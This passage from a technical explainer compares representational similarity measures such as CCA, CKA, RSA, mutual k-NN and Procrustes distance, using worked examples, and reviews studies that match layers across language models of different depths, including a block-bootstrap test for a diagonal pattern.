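CCA gives both comparisons 0.5 because X shares one of its two directions with Y and one with Z. This score correctly describes what linear readouts can recover, but it doesn't reflect that X and Y arrange the photographs almost identically, with dogs separated from cars, while Z groups them by place. CKA distinguishes the two cases sharply, scoring 0.988 for X and Y and 0.012 for X and Z. However, the high score gives almost no indication that a linear readout could tell day from night perfectly using X but no better than chance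 using Y, and the low score doesn't reflect that both X and Z fully encode the time of day.

Kornblith and colleagues show that canonical ridge analysis connects the two indexes. This version of CCA penalizes large readout weights, with a penalty κ that changes each weight of 1 to λ/(λ + κ). After suitable normalization, it gives mean squared CCA for layers of equal width when κ is zero, and it approaches linear CKA as κ grows. For the photographs, κ = 1 gives 0.76 for X with Y and 0.24 for X with Z, between the values in the table. Penalizing only one of the two layers leads to linear regression instead. Kornblith and colleagues advise against using canonical ridge analysis for exploration because the penalty has to be chosen. Cross-validation could choose it, but this takes a lot of computation and would make the result depend on the sample size.

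A large penalty corresponds to a crude decoder, which gives a practical way to interpret CKA. For any target z with one value per example, this decoder gives each feature of X a readout weight equal to its inner product with z. The decoded signal is XXᵀz for layer X and YYᵀz for layer Y. If the values of z are random and independent with variance 1, the expected squared difference between the signals equals the squared Frobenius distance between the two Gram matrices. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) develops this link between similarity measures and decoding for suitably normalized layers. In layer X, the crude decoder recovers the subject at nine times the strength of the time of day. Ordinary regression would amplify the weaker feature and recover both equally well. The choice between CKA and CCA therefore depends partly on whether the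 next stage of computation behaves more like the crude decoder or the regression.

CKA also treats extra width differently from CCA. For the layer of 10 features that lies inside one of 1,000, CCA gives 1. If every direction in each layer has the same variance, linear CKA gives 10/√(10 × 1,000), or 0.1, because the wider layer's other 990 directions count as disagreement. If a few directions hold most of the variance, those 990 hardly matter, and CKA can be near 1. This sensitivity to a few components, or even one, causes some of the patterns that CKA shows in deep networks.

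The theorem about wide layers also does not apply to CKA. Two layers with more features than examples can span the same subspace and still have different Gram matrices, so CKA can distinguish them where CCA cannot. CKA can still give unrelated wide layers high scores on small samples, which unbiased and minibatch estimators are designed to correct.

### Choosing a kernel

A kernel is a function that scores the similarity of two examples and behaves like an inner product, possibly in a space with many more features than the layer has. The linear kernel is the plain inner product. The other common choice is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

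k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

The RBF kernel equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. Kornblith and colleagues set σ to a fraction of the median distance between examples, so that multiplying all activations by 10 doesn't change the score. With kernels that are flexible enough, including the RBF kernel, a true HSIC of zero implies that the two sets of variables are independent. HSIC can then also detect relationships such as that between numbers and their squares.

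As the bandwidth σ of an RBF kernel grows, CKA with that kernel approaches CKA with a linear kernel. For large σ, the RBF kernel is approximately 1 − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/(2σ²). Centering removes the 1 and turns the matrix of squared distances into −2 times the centered linear Gram matrix. The result is the centered linear Gram matrix divided by σ², and this factor cancels in CKA. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (Islam, Liu and Sarkar, 2025) cites a theorem by Alvarez for this result and warns that studies using an RBF kernel without tuning the bandwidth may have the same weaknesses as those using a linear kernel.

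A very small bandwidth instead makes each example similar only to itself, so every layer's table approaches the identity matrix and any two layers score close to 1. This effect is clear with so few photographs. Linear CKA between X and Z is 0.01, while RBF CKA is 0.10 with σ at 0.8 of the median distance, 0.36 at 0.4 and 0.91 at 0.2. With thousands of examples, the diagonal is a much smaller part of the table, so the effect appears at smaller bandwidths.

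Kornblith and colleagues found that linear and RBF kernels gave similar results in most of their experiments, and they use the linear kernel by default. Their translation encoders were an exception. After the residual addition, linear CKA found the matching sublayer 73.6 percent of the time, one of the weakest results at that recording point. RBF CKA found it 76.2, 98.1 and 90.0 percent of the time with σ at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 of the median, and the 98.1 percent was the strongest result there. Anyone using CKA on Transformers therefore has reason to try more than one kernel.

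### What related measures keep of the Gram matrix

Many other indexes start from the same pairwise comparison of examples but keep less of the information or compare the resulting tables differently. *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* (Harvey, Larsen and Williams, 2023) divides the field into methods that compare such tables and methods that first fit a map between the two layers' features.

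**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** correlates the entries of two tables, each containing pairwise comparisons of examples within one layer. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes RSA as a choice of two functions, one to compare the examples and another to compare the tables. The second function receives only the entries below the diagonal, since each table is symmetric. A common version takes the Pearson correlation of two lists of distances, much as Laakso and Cottrell did. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) describes a version that uses the Spearman correlation, which correlates the entries' ranks.

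RSA and CKA usually give different numbers, but *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis* (Williams, 2024) shows that they largely coincide once RSA includes a centering step. The squared distance between examples i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. The term Kᵢᵢ is constant along a row and Kⱼⱼ is constant down a column, so centering removes both and leaves −2HKH. The cosine between two centered tables of squared distances is therefore exactly linear CKA.

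Without centering, the photographs give quite different results. In X, two photographs have a squared distance of 1 if they share a subject, 9 if they share a time of day and 10 if they share a place. In Y these distances are 1, 10 and 9, and in Z they are 10, 9 and 1. The Pearson correlation is 0.98 between X and Y and −0.66 between X and Z. Unlike CKA, RSA can be negative. Replacing the distances with their ranks lowers the correlation between X and Y to 0.5, because swapping 9 and 10 then counts as much as swapping 1 and 9. Ranks protect against a few extreme distances, but they also treat tiny differences as full steps.

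With more examples, these choices may matter less. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) compared brain regions with vision and language models while people viewed scenes. Replacing Pearson with Spearman correlation barely changed the scores across regions (the two sets correlated at 0.99). CKA scores correlated with the original ones at 0.91, but they were higher for a region of the lateral visual cortex and lower for early visual areas, which the study attributes to CKA's emphasis on a few dominant components.

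**Mutual k-NN** compares only the identities of each example's nearest neighbours. For each example, it finds the k nearest neighbours in each layer and computes the fraction that appear in both lists. The index averages this fraction over all examples. A text with 7 of its 10 nearest neighbours in both lists contributes 0.7. *ReSi* includes the closely related Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct neighbours in the two lists, giving 7/13, or 0.54, for the same text. Rank similarity, another measure in the benchmark, also accounts for the order of the shared neighbours.

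Mutual k-NN is easy to confuse with mutual nearest neighbours, which Lu and colleagues define as pairs of points, one from each of two sets, that are among each other's nearest neighbours across the sets. Finding these pairs requires distances between points in different layers, so layers of different widths must first be mapped into a common space. Mutual k-NN needs distances only within each layer. Lu and colleagues trace its use for comparing models to Huh and colleagues in 2024, and recommend neighbour-based measures when local structure in meaning matters.

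Mutual k-NN can also be written as a cosine if each layer's table is replaced with one that has a 1 where example j is among the k nearest neighbours of example i, and a 0 elsewhere. Each table then contains nk ones, so the cosine is the total number of shared neighbours divided by nk, which is mutual k-NN. Moving two clusters of texts far apart doesn't change mutual k-NN as long as no neighbour changes, but the separation between the clusters can dominate a CKA score.

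**Orthogonal Procrustes distance** rotates one layer to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains. For centered layers of equal width, the squared distance is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖²_F over all rotations and reflections Q. It equals

‖X‖²_F + ‖Y‖²_F − 2‖YᵀX‖_*

where ‖YᵀX‖_*, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. Linear CKA uses the sum of their squares. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, first scale each layer to a Frobenius norm of 1, which makes the squared distance run from 0 to 2. Layers of unequal width pose no difficulty, because the formula works for any widths and agrees with adding columns of zeros to the narrower layer.

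Harvey and colleagues prove that Procrustes distance, which is computed by fitting a map between features, is also a distance between Gram matrices. A centered Gram matrix determines a layer's centered activations only up to rotation and reflection, so many activation matrices share the same one. The Procrustes distance between two layers is the smallest distance between any activation matrix with the first layer's Gram matrix and any with the second's. Mathematicians call this the Bures distance, and physicists use it to compare quantum states. Because it is a distance between Gram matrices, Procrustes distance obeys the triangle inequality even when the layers have different widths, so the distance between two layers never exceeds the sum of their distances to a third.

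Scaling the layers to norm 1 and subtracting half the squared distance from 1 converts the distance to a similarity that can be compared with CKA. For X and Y this similarity is 0.9, the share of each layer's variance along the common direction. The direction that differs holds the other 10 percent of the variance and lowers the similarity by 0.1, but it lowers CKA by only 0.012. Harvey and colleagues found in simulations that the two scores can differ by a factor of two or three. They also derive limits on how far apart the scores can be, but these widen with the rank of the Gram matrices and constrain the scores very little for layers with thousands of dimensions.

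| Index | What it uses | X with Y | X with Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | All entries, centered | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| RSA, Pearson | Squared distances, up to shift and scale | 0.98 | −0.66 |
| RSA, Spearman | The order of the distances | 0.5 | −1 |
| Mutual k-NN, k = 1 | The nearest neighbour | 1 | 0 |
| Procrustes similarity | The shapes after the best rotation | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Unlike mean CCA, the indices in the table all give X and Y a higher similarity than X and Z. However, their values for X and Y range from 0.5 to 1, so a threshold for "similar", such as 0.8, is meaningless unless the index is named.

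### Manifold kernels and unnormalized distances

Several newer measures combine CKA's weighted comparison with the local view of mutual k-NN. Manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), introduced by Islam and colleagues, is based on the idea that activations often lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the layer's space. Distances through the surrounding space can then mislead, just as a straight line through the Earth is shorter than the journey between two cities. MKA gives each example a nonzero similarity only to its k nearest neighbours. The similarity falls with distance, at a rate adjusted for each example so that every row of the table has the same sum, which limits the influence of outliers. The table isn't symmetric, since a remote point's nearest neighbours may each have k other points closer to them. MKA centers only the table's rows.

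The first test of MKA compared a Swiss roll with an S-curve, which look different but should match because both can be flattened without tearing. On 1,000 points from each, RBF CKA with σ at the median distance gave the pair a low score, while MKA and CKA with a smaller bandwidth gave it a high score. A second test placed 500 points on five concentric rings and merged the rings one at a time until one remained. A good index should fall steadily as the rings merge. CKA at the median bandwidth and SVCCA did not track the change. MKA ranked the stages correctly for every number of neighbours tested, while a simpler variant, which applies an RBF kernel to the nearest neighbours only, did so only when that number was small.

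Results on trained networks are more mixed. Islam and colleagues ran the six tests of *ReSi*. One checks whether similarity falls with the distance between layers of one network, and another checks whether an index can separate networks trained with different amounts of label noise. MKA had the best average rank on seven image networks and did about as well as other local methods on graph networks. Ordinary CKA was clearly better on the language models BERT and ALBERT, so these tests give no reason to replace it with MKA for comparing language models. The simpler nearest-neighbour variant of CKA matched or beat MKA in many cases, so most of the gain seems to come from ignoring distant pairs, while MKA's kernel seems to add mainly stability when k changes.

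Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, change the last step of CKA instead of the kernel. They divide each layer's centered Gram matrix by the layer's width and measure the distance between the two matrices, without normalizing by their norms. This distance has an estimator whose average over random samples of examples and neurons equals the true value, and they prove that no such estimator exists for CKA or squared Procrustes distance. They also bound the estimate's variance by a quantity that shrinks in proportion to 1/M + 1/N, where M is the number of examples and N the number of neurons sampled from each system, or faster when the two systems are close. Under mild conditions, the bound doesn't worsen with the dimension of the inputs, so comparing responses to natural images need not take vastly more data than comparing responses to simple patterns.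 Simulated networks, trained image networks and recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys all followed the predicted pattern.

Xiong and colleagues advise keeping M and N about equal, since adding examples eventually stops helping when there are few neurons. This matters most for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the cells. In artificial networks, researchers can record every neuron in a layer, so only the choice of examples introduces sampling error, unless the layer is treated as a sample from a wider population of possible neurons. Their measure also lets researchers place many networks on a single map whose distances exactly match the estimated ones, after a small correction for noise. However, it is sensitive to scale. A layer and a copy of it multiplied by 10 have a CKA of 1, but the centered kernel distance between them is large. When activations grow with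 depth, this distance can separate layers that differ little except in the scale of their activations. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge the problem and do not claim that their measure is better than CKA overall.

### Memory and time

Linear CKA has two formulas, and which one needs less computation depends on the numbers of examples and features. The Gram version builds two n by n matrices, which takes about n²(p₁ + p₂) multiplications. The feature version builds YᵀX, XᵀX and YᵀY, which takes about n(p₁² + p₁p₂ + p₂²). Centering the features first adds about one operation per activation. notebook.community's *Demo code for "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited"*, a copy of the code for the CKA paper, notes that the feature version is typically faster when there are fewer features than examples.

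For one pair of layers from the two language models, with 4,096 and 8,192 features and 2,000 texts, the Gram version needs about 49 billion multiplications and the feature version about 235 billion. Above roughly 9,600 texts, the feature version needs fewer. The Gram version has a larger advantage when filling the whole layer-by-layer similarity matrix, because each layer's Gram matrix can be reused. The models have 32 and 80 layers, so there are 112 Gram matrices to compute, and each of the 2,560 scores then takes only one pass over two of them. The total is about 3 trillion multiplications, against 184 trillion for the feature version, which must build a new YᵀX for every pair. By this count, the Gram version needs fewer multiplications up to about 116,000 texts.

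Memory usually runs out first. A Gram matrix for 2,000 texts takes 16 megabytes with four-byte numbers, and all 112 take 1.8 gigabytes. When every token has its own row, the matrices are much larger, and each one takes 23 gigabytes for the 75,804 tokens in the translation experiment. The largest table in the feature version is 8,192 by 8,192 and takes 0.27 gigabytes regardless of the number of rows. For convolutional layers, the version that uses less memory depends on whether positions are averaged or flattened. With 10,000 images, averaging 192 channels over their positions gives 192 by 192 tables, so the feature version needs far less memory. If the same layer is flattened into 12,288 columns, the Gram version needs less.

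RBF CKA needs the n by n comparison because the RBF kernel has no exact feature version of manageable size. RSA also needs it, and its Spearman version must sort almost 2 million distances per layer for 2,000 texts. Mutual k-NN computes the same distances but can discard most of them along the way, keeping only 20,000 neighbour labels per layer when k is 10. Procrustes distance takes the most computation of these measures for wide layers, because it needs the singular values of YᵀX for each of the 2,560 pairs. When there are fewer texts than features, an equivalent Gram matrix formula reduces this to decomposing a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix per pair.

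## Finding which layer matches which

The usual way to match the layers of two networks is to pick the highest-scoring column in each row of the layer-by-layer similarity matrix. This gives every layer of one network a best match in the other. The procedure requires no knowledge of either architecture, and it always returns matches, even for two networks that have nothing in common.

Suppose network A has two layers, network B has three, and a similarity index gives these scores:

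| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| A2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Reading along the rows matches A1 with B1 and A2 with B2. Reading down the columns matches B1 with A1, B2 with A1, and B3 with A2. So the best match for A2 is B2, but the best match for B2 is A1. This happens even with a symmetric index, because the row compares A2 with different layers of B, while the column compares B2 with different layers of A. Keeping only the pairs that are each other's best match removes the conflict, but here it leaves only A1 with B1.

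The best match also doesn't show how close the other candidates' scores were. In the row for A2, B2 scores only 0.1 higher than B3. In a deep network, several neighbouring layers may score almost the same, so a different sample of texts can move the match by several layers. The highest of many noisy scores also tends to be too high. Finally, matching each layer separately doesn't keep the matches in order, so other methods align all the layers jointly.

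Pairing by relative depth ignores the scores altogether. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, give a common form of the rule. Layer l of a target network with L_t layers takes as its partner layer

⌊(L_s / L_t) × l⌋

of a source network with L_s layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. The result depends on how one numbers the layers. With numbering from 1, the rule pairs A2 with B3, and with numbering from 0 it pairs A2 with B2. For the earlier example of language models with 32 and 80 layers, the two conventions differ by one or two layers. Another fixed rule, terminal alignment, pairs the last layers of the two networks and counts backwards from there, so the earliest layers of the deeper network have no partner.

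### The identification test

Kornblith and colleagues tested the best-match procedure on networks where the correct match is known. They trained ten convolutional networks of the same architecture on CIFAR-10, starting from different random weights. Each network has ten layers, and they compared all but the output layer. For each of these nine layers in every network, they found the best match in each of the other networks and counted how often it was the layer in the same position. Random guessing among the nine candidates would be right 11.1 percent of the time.

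They ran the same test on the ten Transformer encoders described earlier. Each encoder has 12 sublayers, so guessing would be right 8.3 percent of the time. The table gives the range over the four recording points in a sublayer.

| Index | Convolutional networks, % correct | Transformer encoders, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 87.8–95.3 |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
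| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87.0–96.1 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 36.9–83.7 |
| Linear HSIC | 22.2 | not reported |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |
| RBF CKA, σ at 0.4 of the median | 99.1 | 89.1–98.1 |

Linear CKA made about six mistakes in 810 searches across ten convolutional networks with nine layers each. Linear HSIC, which is linear CKA without the normalization, was 77 percentage points less accurate. Kornblith and colleagues tried different variance thresholds for SVCCA, but none revealed the order of the layers.

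The 1.4 percent for mean CCA is well below chance, so the index must systematically give certain wrong layers higher scores than the right one. Width is a likely cause, because the chance level of CCA rises with the width of the wider layer. If the feature maps are flattened, the first layer has 16,384 features and the pooling layer near the end has 64. Matching every layer to the same one would also give 11.1 percent, the figure for PWCCA.

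Every index passed on the Transformer encoders, whose layers all have equal width. Even the weakest result, 36.9 percent for linear regression after the residual addition, is more than four times the chance level. CCA's failure on the convolutional networks therefore doesn't rule it out for language models, where the candidates in a row of the similarity matrix usually have the same width. CKA's near-perfect score doesn't carry over either, since PWCCA beat linear CKA by about ten points or more at three of the four recording points.

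Passing the test also doesn't guarantee good matches between different architectures. Two copies of one architecture share incidental features that reveal a layer's position, such as the size of its feature map or the difference in scale between self-attention and feed-forward sublayers. A network with another design may not have these features in the same places.

### Extra layers between the old ones

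When two networks have different depths, the identification test can't be scored because the correct layer matches aren't known. We can only judge whether the pattern in the similarity matrix makes sense. For example, the first ten layers of an 18-layer network might match a 10-layer network one for one, with the last eight layers doing further processing. Or each layer of the 10-layer network might match a short run of layers in the 18-layer one, in the same order.

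Kornblith and colleagues found the stretched pattern when they used linear CKA to compare convolutional networks of different depths, with and without residual connections, on the CIFAR-10 test images. As the networks got deeper, the new layers appeared to be "inserted in between the old layers". When this happens, relative depth is a reasonable guide to which layers match.

The networks' design accounts for some of this. The plain networks, which have no residual connections, shrink their feature maps at fixed stages, and Kornblith and colleagues deepened them by repeating layers within each stage. The map first halves in size at layer 3 of the 10-layer network and layer 6 of the 18-layer one, then halves again at layers 6 and 12. The new layers therefore sit between the old ones by construction, and an index that responded only to map size would also produce a stretched diagonal. This is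 a real concern because in their ResNet-62, layers with the same map size resembled each other more than layers with different map sizes.

They also compared a 10-layer plain network with a 14-layer residual network using all of their indexes, and reported that only CKA revealed a meaningful correspondence. They used the training images because CCA needs many examples. "Meaningful" here means that the matrix showed a recognizable diagonal, which is weaker evidence than the identification test because it assumes in advance what a correct correspondence looks like.

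The problem of map size does not arise in language models, because their blocks all have the same form and width. This also means that the size of a layer's activations doesn't indicate its position.

### Twenty-four language models

Wolfram and Schein (2025) made the most systematic comparison of language models with different depths, in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They took 24 models with publicly available weights from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The models have 1 to 70 billion parameters and 16 to 80 layers. For each of 2,048 texts sampled from OpenWebText, which is mostly news articles, they recorded the last token's activations at the end of every block. They then scored every pair of layers with mutual k-NN, the average share of nearest neighbours that two layers have in common, using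 ten neighbours and cosine distance. This gave a layer-by-layer similarity matrix for each of the 276 pairs of models.

Wolfram and Schein illustrate the result with a single text about training for ice climbing. Seven of its ten nearest neighbours are the same at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, and six are the same at layer 30 of Llama and layer 40 of Gemma. Yet layers 10 and 30 of Llama have no neighbour in common. Two random sets of ten texts would share about 0.05 texts on average. Many of the neighbours at Llama's layer 10 and Gemma's layer 20 end with an invitation to follow someone on Twitter, although they look unrelated at first. Wolfram and Schein found no such superficial link between the neighbours at Llama's layer 30 and Gemma's layer 40.

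These two pairs of layers fit relative depth unequally well. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42.

| Layer of Llama-3.1-8B | Its relative depth | Layer at the same relative depth in Gemma-2-9B | Layer in the example | Its relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31% | 13.1 | 20 | 48% |
| 30 | 94% | 39.4 | 40 | 95% |

Layer 40 is almost exactly at the proportional depth, while layer 20 is seven layers too deep. The example shows that two layers can agree on most of a text's neighbours when their relative depths differ by 16 percentage points. It doesn't contradict the general pattern, because it concerns one text, and Wolfram and Schein don't claim that layer 20 is the best match for layer 10.

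For web text, the similarity matrices between models have a bright diagonal, meaning that each layer of one model best matches a layer at roughly the same relative depth in the other. Wolfram and Schein report that no pair of models departs far from this pattern. The diagonal remained when they resized every matrix to the same square shape and averaged them. Changing k, the number of nearest neighbours used, raised or lowered the scores but didn't change the pattern, even at k = 1.

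Matching layers by relative depth works less well when one model is much deeper than the other. Wolfram and Schein compared Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 layers, with Mistral-7B, which has 32. The early layers corresponded almost one to one. Many of the larger model's middle layers matched just a few layers of the smaller one. The late layers all resembled one another, so the diagonal was less distinct there.

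Wolfram and Schein say that the first 15 to 20 layers generally correspond one to one with little compression. If that holds for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, layer 15 of Mistral-7B matches roughly layer 15 of Llama-3.1-70B, and the remaining 17 layers of Mistral-7B would have to cover the remaining 65 of the larger model, or almost four each. Pairing by relative depth would instead match layer 15 of Mistral-7B to layer 37 or 38. "Roughly proportional" therefore describes the whole set of models fairly well, but it could be off by more than 20 layers at some points in the most unequal pairs.

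They suggest an explanation based on what the layers do. Every language model has to parse its input, so small and large models would use a similar number of layers for this. The middle layers may do more abstract and optional work, which a small model would fit into fewer layers. The similarity scores fit this explanation but don't test it, since the study did not measure what any layer computes.

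### Testing for a diagonal in a rectangle

A square matrix has an obvious diagonal, but a matrix with 80 rows and 32 columns doesn't. To test the pattern statistically, Wolfram and Schein define a generalized diagonal. Let the deeper model have n layers and the shallower one m, and let i and j be layers of each. The generalized diagonal contains every cell with

j ≤ i ≤ j + n − m

This reduces to i = j when the depths are equal, and is otherwise a band from one corner of the rectangle to the opposite one.

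The band contains exactly those cells that an order-preserving, one-to-one matching could use. In such a matching, every layer of the shallower model has a different partner in the deeper one, and the partners are in the same order. The j − 1 layers before layer j all have different partners that come before layer j's partner, so layer j's partner can be no earlier than layer j of the deeper model. Counting back from the end in the same way shows that it can be no later than layer j + n − m.

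For each pair of models, the test compares the mean similarity inside the band with the mean outside it. The mean inside was higher for every pair. Wolfram and Schein used two methods to calculate the probability of such a difference arising by chance.

Their simpler calculation is a one-sided t-test that treats every cell as an independent measurement. The largest p-value for any pair of models was 8 × 10⁻⁷. This is the right p-value to report because the claim is that every pair has the pattern, including the pair with the weakest evidence. It needs no correction for testing many pairs.

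But the cells are not independent. All the cells in a row involve the same layer, and adjacent layers resemble each other because each block adds its output to its input. A t-test counts many near-copies of one measurement as separate evidence. The other calculation, a block bootstrap, allows for this:

1. Cut the similarity matrix into overlapping blocks of 5 by 5 cells, wrapping around at the edges so that every cell is equally likely to appear.
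2. Draw blocks at random, with replacement, and assemble them into a new matrix of the original size. Nearby cells keep their resemblance, but the large-scale pattern is scrambled.
3. Compute the difference between the mean inside the band and the mean outside it.
4. Repeat this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of scrambled matrices whose difference is at least as large as the real one.

For most pairs of models, no scrambled matrix produced a difference as large as the real one. The largest p-value was 4.84 × 10⁻³, and with blocks of 10 by 10 cells it was 0.0154. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05 but much larger than the p-value from the t-test, which exaggerated the evidence by assuming independence.

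The meaning of a significant result depends heavily on the difference in depth. The band has n − m + 1 cells in each of its m columns, so it fills (n − m + 1)/n of the matrix. The table gives this share for depths that occur among the 24 models.

| Depths of the two models | Cells in the band | Cells in the matrix | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 and 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 3% |
| 42 and 32 | 352 | 1,344 | 26% |
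| 80 and 32 | 1,568 | 2,560 | 61% |
| 80 and 16 | 1,040 | 1,280 | 81% |

For two 32-layer models, the test compares layers in identical positions with all other pairs, so it is quite specific. For models with 80 and 32 layers, most of the matrix counts as diagonal. The cells outside this band form two triangles of 496 cells each, in opposite corners, which pair very early layers of one model with much later layers of the other. A significant result then shows that these corners score lower on average than the broad region between them. Two models could pass if early layers resembled early layers and late layers resembled late ones, with no finer order.

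The test also can't confirm proportionality, because the band includes both the line of equal relative depth and two edges along which matching isn't proportional. Along one edge, the first 32 layers of the deeper model match the shallower model's layers one to one. Along the other, the last 32 do, which is terminal alignment. The ice-climbing example falls on this second edge, since its matched layers (10 with 20, and 30 with 40) are 10 apart, the same as the difference in depth between the two models. The evidence for proportional matching comes from the positions of the best matches, which Wolfram and Schein plot but don't test for significance.

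The bootstrap scrambles cells but doesn't resample the texts, so the p-values don't measure how much the matrices would vary with a different set of 2,048 texts. The 276 pairs also aren't independent evidence, because the 24 models come from five developers and at least four of the models are instruction-tuned versions (further trained to follow instructions) of others on the list.

### When the diagonal disappears

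Changing the input texts can weaken or remove the diagonal. Wolfram and Schein found the diagonal with film reviews and news articles, but not with 2,048 random strings, each made of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks. With the random strings, different models still shared many nearest neighbours, but the best-matching layers were no longer at corresponding depths. Early and late layers all resembled one another, while the middle layers of different models did not.

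This is partly because early and late layers tended to group strings by their last few characters, so a string ending in "Uc" had other strings ending in "Uc" as its neighbours. Because all these layers grouped strings by the same superficial feature, they scored as similar wherever they were in the network. A best-match search on these matrices could easily pair an early layer with a late one, and you couldn't tell from the high score that the match was superficial.

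They also gave English book passages to one model and German translations of the same passages to the other. The scores were lower than when both models read the same language, but a weak diagonal remained, and the middle layers were more similar to each other than to early or late ones. For the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B, web text gave a strong diagonal at every depth, while prompts written to test whether a model follows instructions gave much lower similarity in the later layers. So the similarity between two models at the same depth can depend on the inputs, even when the models share an architecture and training history.

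*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) also shows that the inputs matter. It compares models at equal relative depths and reports that natural sentences give higher alignment at every depth than word lists, sentences built from invented words, or lists of invented words. The gap is larger in the later layers than in the first. Because the comparison fixes the pairing in advance, a lower score could mean that no layer of the other model is similar, or that the similar layer is at another depth, which the random strings show can happen.

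### Are early layers more alike than late ones?

Researchers had seen a diagonal in language models before 2025, though less consistently. In *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models* (2020), Wu, Belinkov and colleagues compared versions of ELMo, GPT, BERT and XLNet, language models from 2018 and 2019 with 3 to 24 layers. They ran the models on the development set of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text, and made each word a row of the activation matrix. They used SVCCA, PWCCA, linear CKA and measures that compare individual neurons.

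Under linear CKA, layers of the 12-layer BERT-base were most similar to layers at the same relative depth in the 24-layer BERT-large. However, lower layers of XLNet resembled higher layers of BERT. Wu and colleagues attribute this to XLNet's training task, in which the model predicts words in varying orders. In parallel work, they found that BERT needed features mostly from its higher layers to do well on language tasks, while XLNet's lower and middle layers were enough. Matching XLNet to BERT by relative depth would have paired layers that play different roles, so matching each layer to the most similar one seems to have worked better.

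Wu and colleagues also found that lower layers were more similar across architectures than higher layers. They attribute this to the lower layers being closer to the input, which is the same words for every model. In Wolfram and Schein's study, however, the best match for a middle or late layer scored about as high as the best match for an early one.

The two studies differ in their models, inputs and indexes, so it is hard to say which difference is responsible. The choice of rows is one plausible cause. When every word is a row, repeated words create a simple pattern that any model's first layers can share, because these layers have mixed in little of the surrounding text. Wolfram and Schein used one row per text, taken at its last token, which leaves fewer such repetitions. The index may also matter, because linear CKA depends mostly on a few high-variance directions, whereas mutual k-NN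 depends only on which texts lie closest to each other.

A study of the Pythia models, which were trained on the same data at different sizes, suggests that the similarity index affects how clearly layers match. In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) used CKA to compare three smaller models with one of 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers were highly similar, as in Wu and colleagues' results. The matrices showed block structure, in which long runs of layers score as nearly identical, rather than a clear diagonal. The best match within such a block means little because many layers have nearly the same score.

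The 2.8-billion-parameter model was an exception. Its middle layers had low similarity to those of every other Pythia model with at least a billion parameters, even though the models shared a developer and training data. Brown and colleagues note that its initial block had two layers while the others had three, and that its architecture departs from the family's usual scaling pattern.

### Results from 2026

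Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, report a partial exception to the diagonal. They studied 25 vision models and 19 language models using images and captions. Their measure reduces each layer's activations to the same number of dimensions, gives every direction equal variance, and rotates one model's activations to fit the other's. For a pair of inputs, it then takes the difference between their activations in each model and computes the cosine between the two differences. A high score means the direction from one input to the other is similar in both models.

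For pairs of vision models, the similarity matrix had a diagonal, meaning that layers matched layers at a similar relative depth. For pairs of language models, similarity was spread broadly over the matrix, especially in the middle and deep layers. When Shang and colleagues compared language models with vision models, nearly every layer of the language model resembled the deep layers of the vision model. They suggest that vision models build up meaning gradually from simple visual features, while language models represent meaning from the first layer on.

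This result doesn't directly contradict Wolfram and Schein's, because Shang and colleagues used a measure that ignores differences in variance and averaged activations over tokens rather than using the last token's. They also did not compute mutual k-NN or CKA. But their result shows that the layers of two language models can share a good deal of structure regardless of depth. Nearest neighbours may change from layer to layer while broader relations between texts stay much the same.

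Sudakov and colleagues come closest to replicating the diagonal, without using a similarity index. They trained a system called MATCHA to predict all the layers of one language model from all the layers of another. For each target layer, MATCHA takes a weighted average of the source layers, with weights that depend on the prompt, and then converts the result into the target model's features with a transformation shared by all layers. The weights form a matrix with one row per target layer and one column per source layer, which shows which source layers contribute to each prediction. They trained MATCHA on about a thousand conversations, using the last token of each prompt, for all 42 ordered pairs of seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

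For the most part, the learned weights preserved the order of the layers and lay near the line of equal relative depth. When the models differed in depth, the pattern curved in the middle. Each target layer also drew on several neighbouring source layers instead of a single one. Pairs that included the Gemma model had a less clear pattern and less accurate predictions.

Sudakov and colleagues then replaced the learned weights with fixed rules and trained the rest of the system the same way. The table shows how often the true target activation was the nearest neighbour of the predicted one.

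| How the source layers are chosen | Models of similar size | Larger to smaller | Smaller to larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.808 |
| Relative depth | 0.727 | 0.757 | 0.686 |
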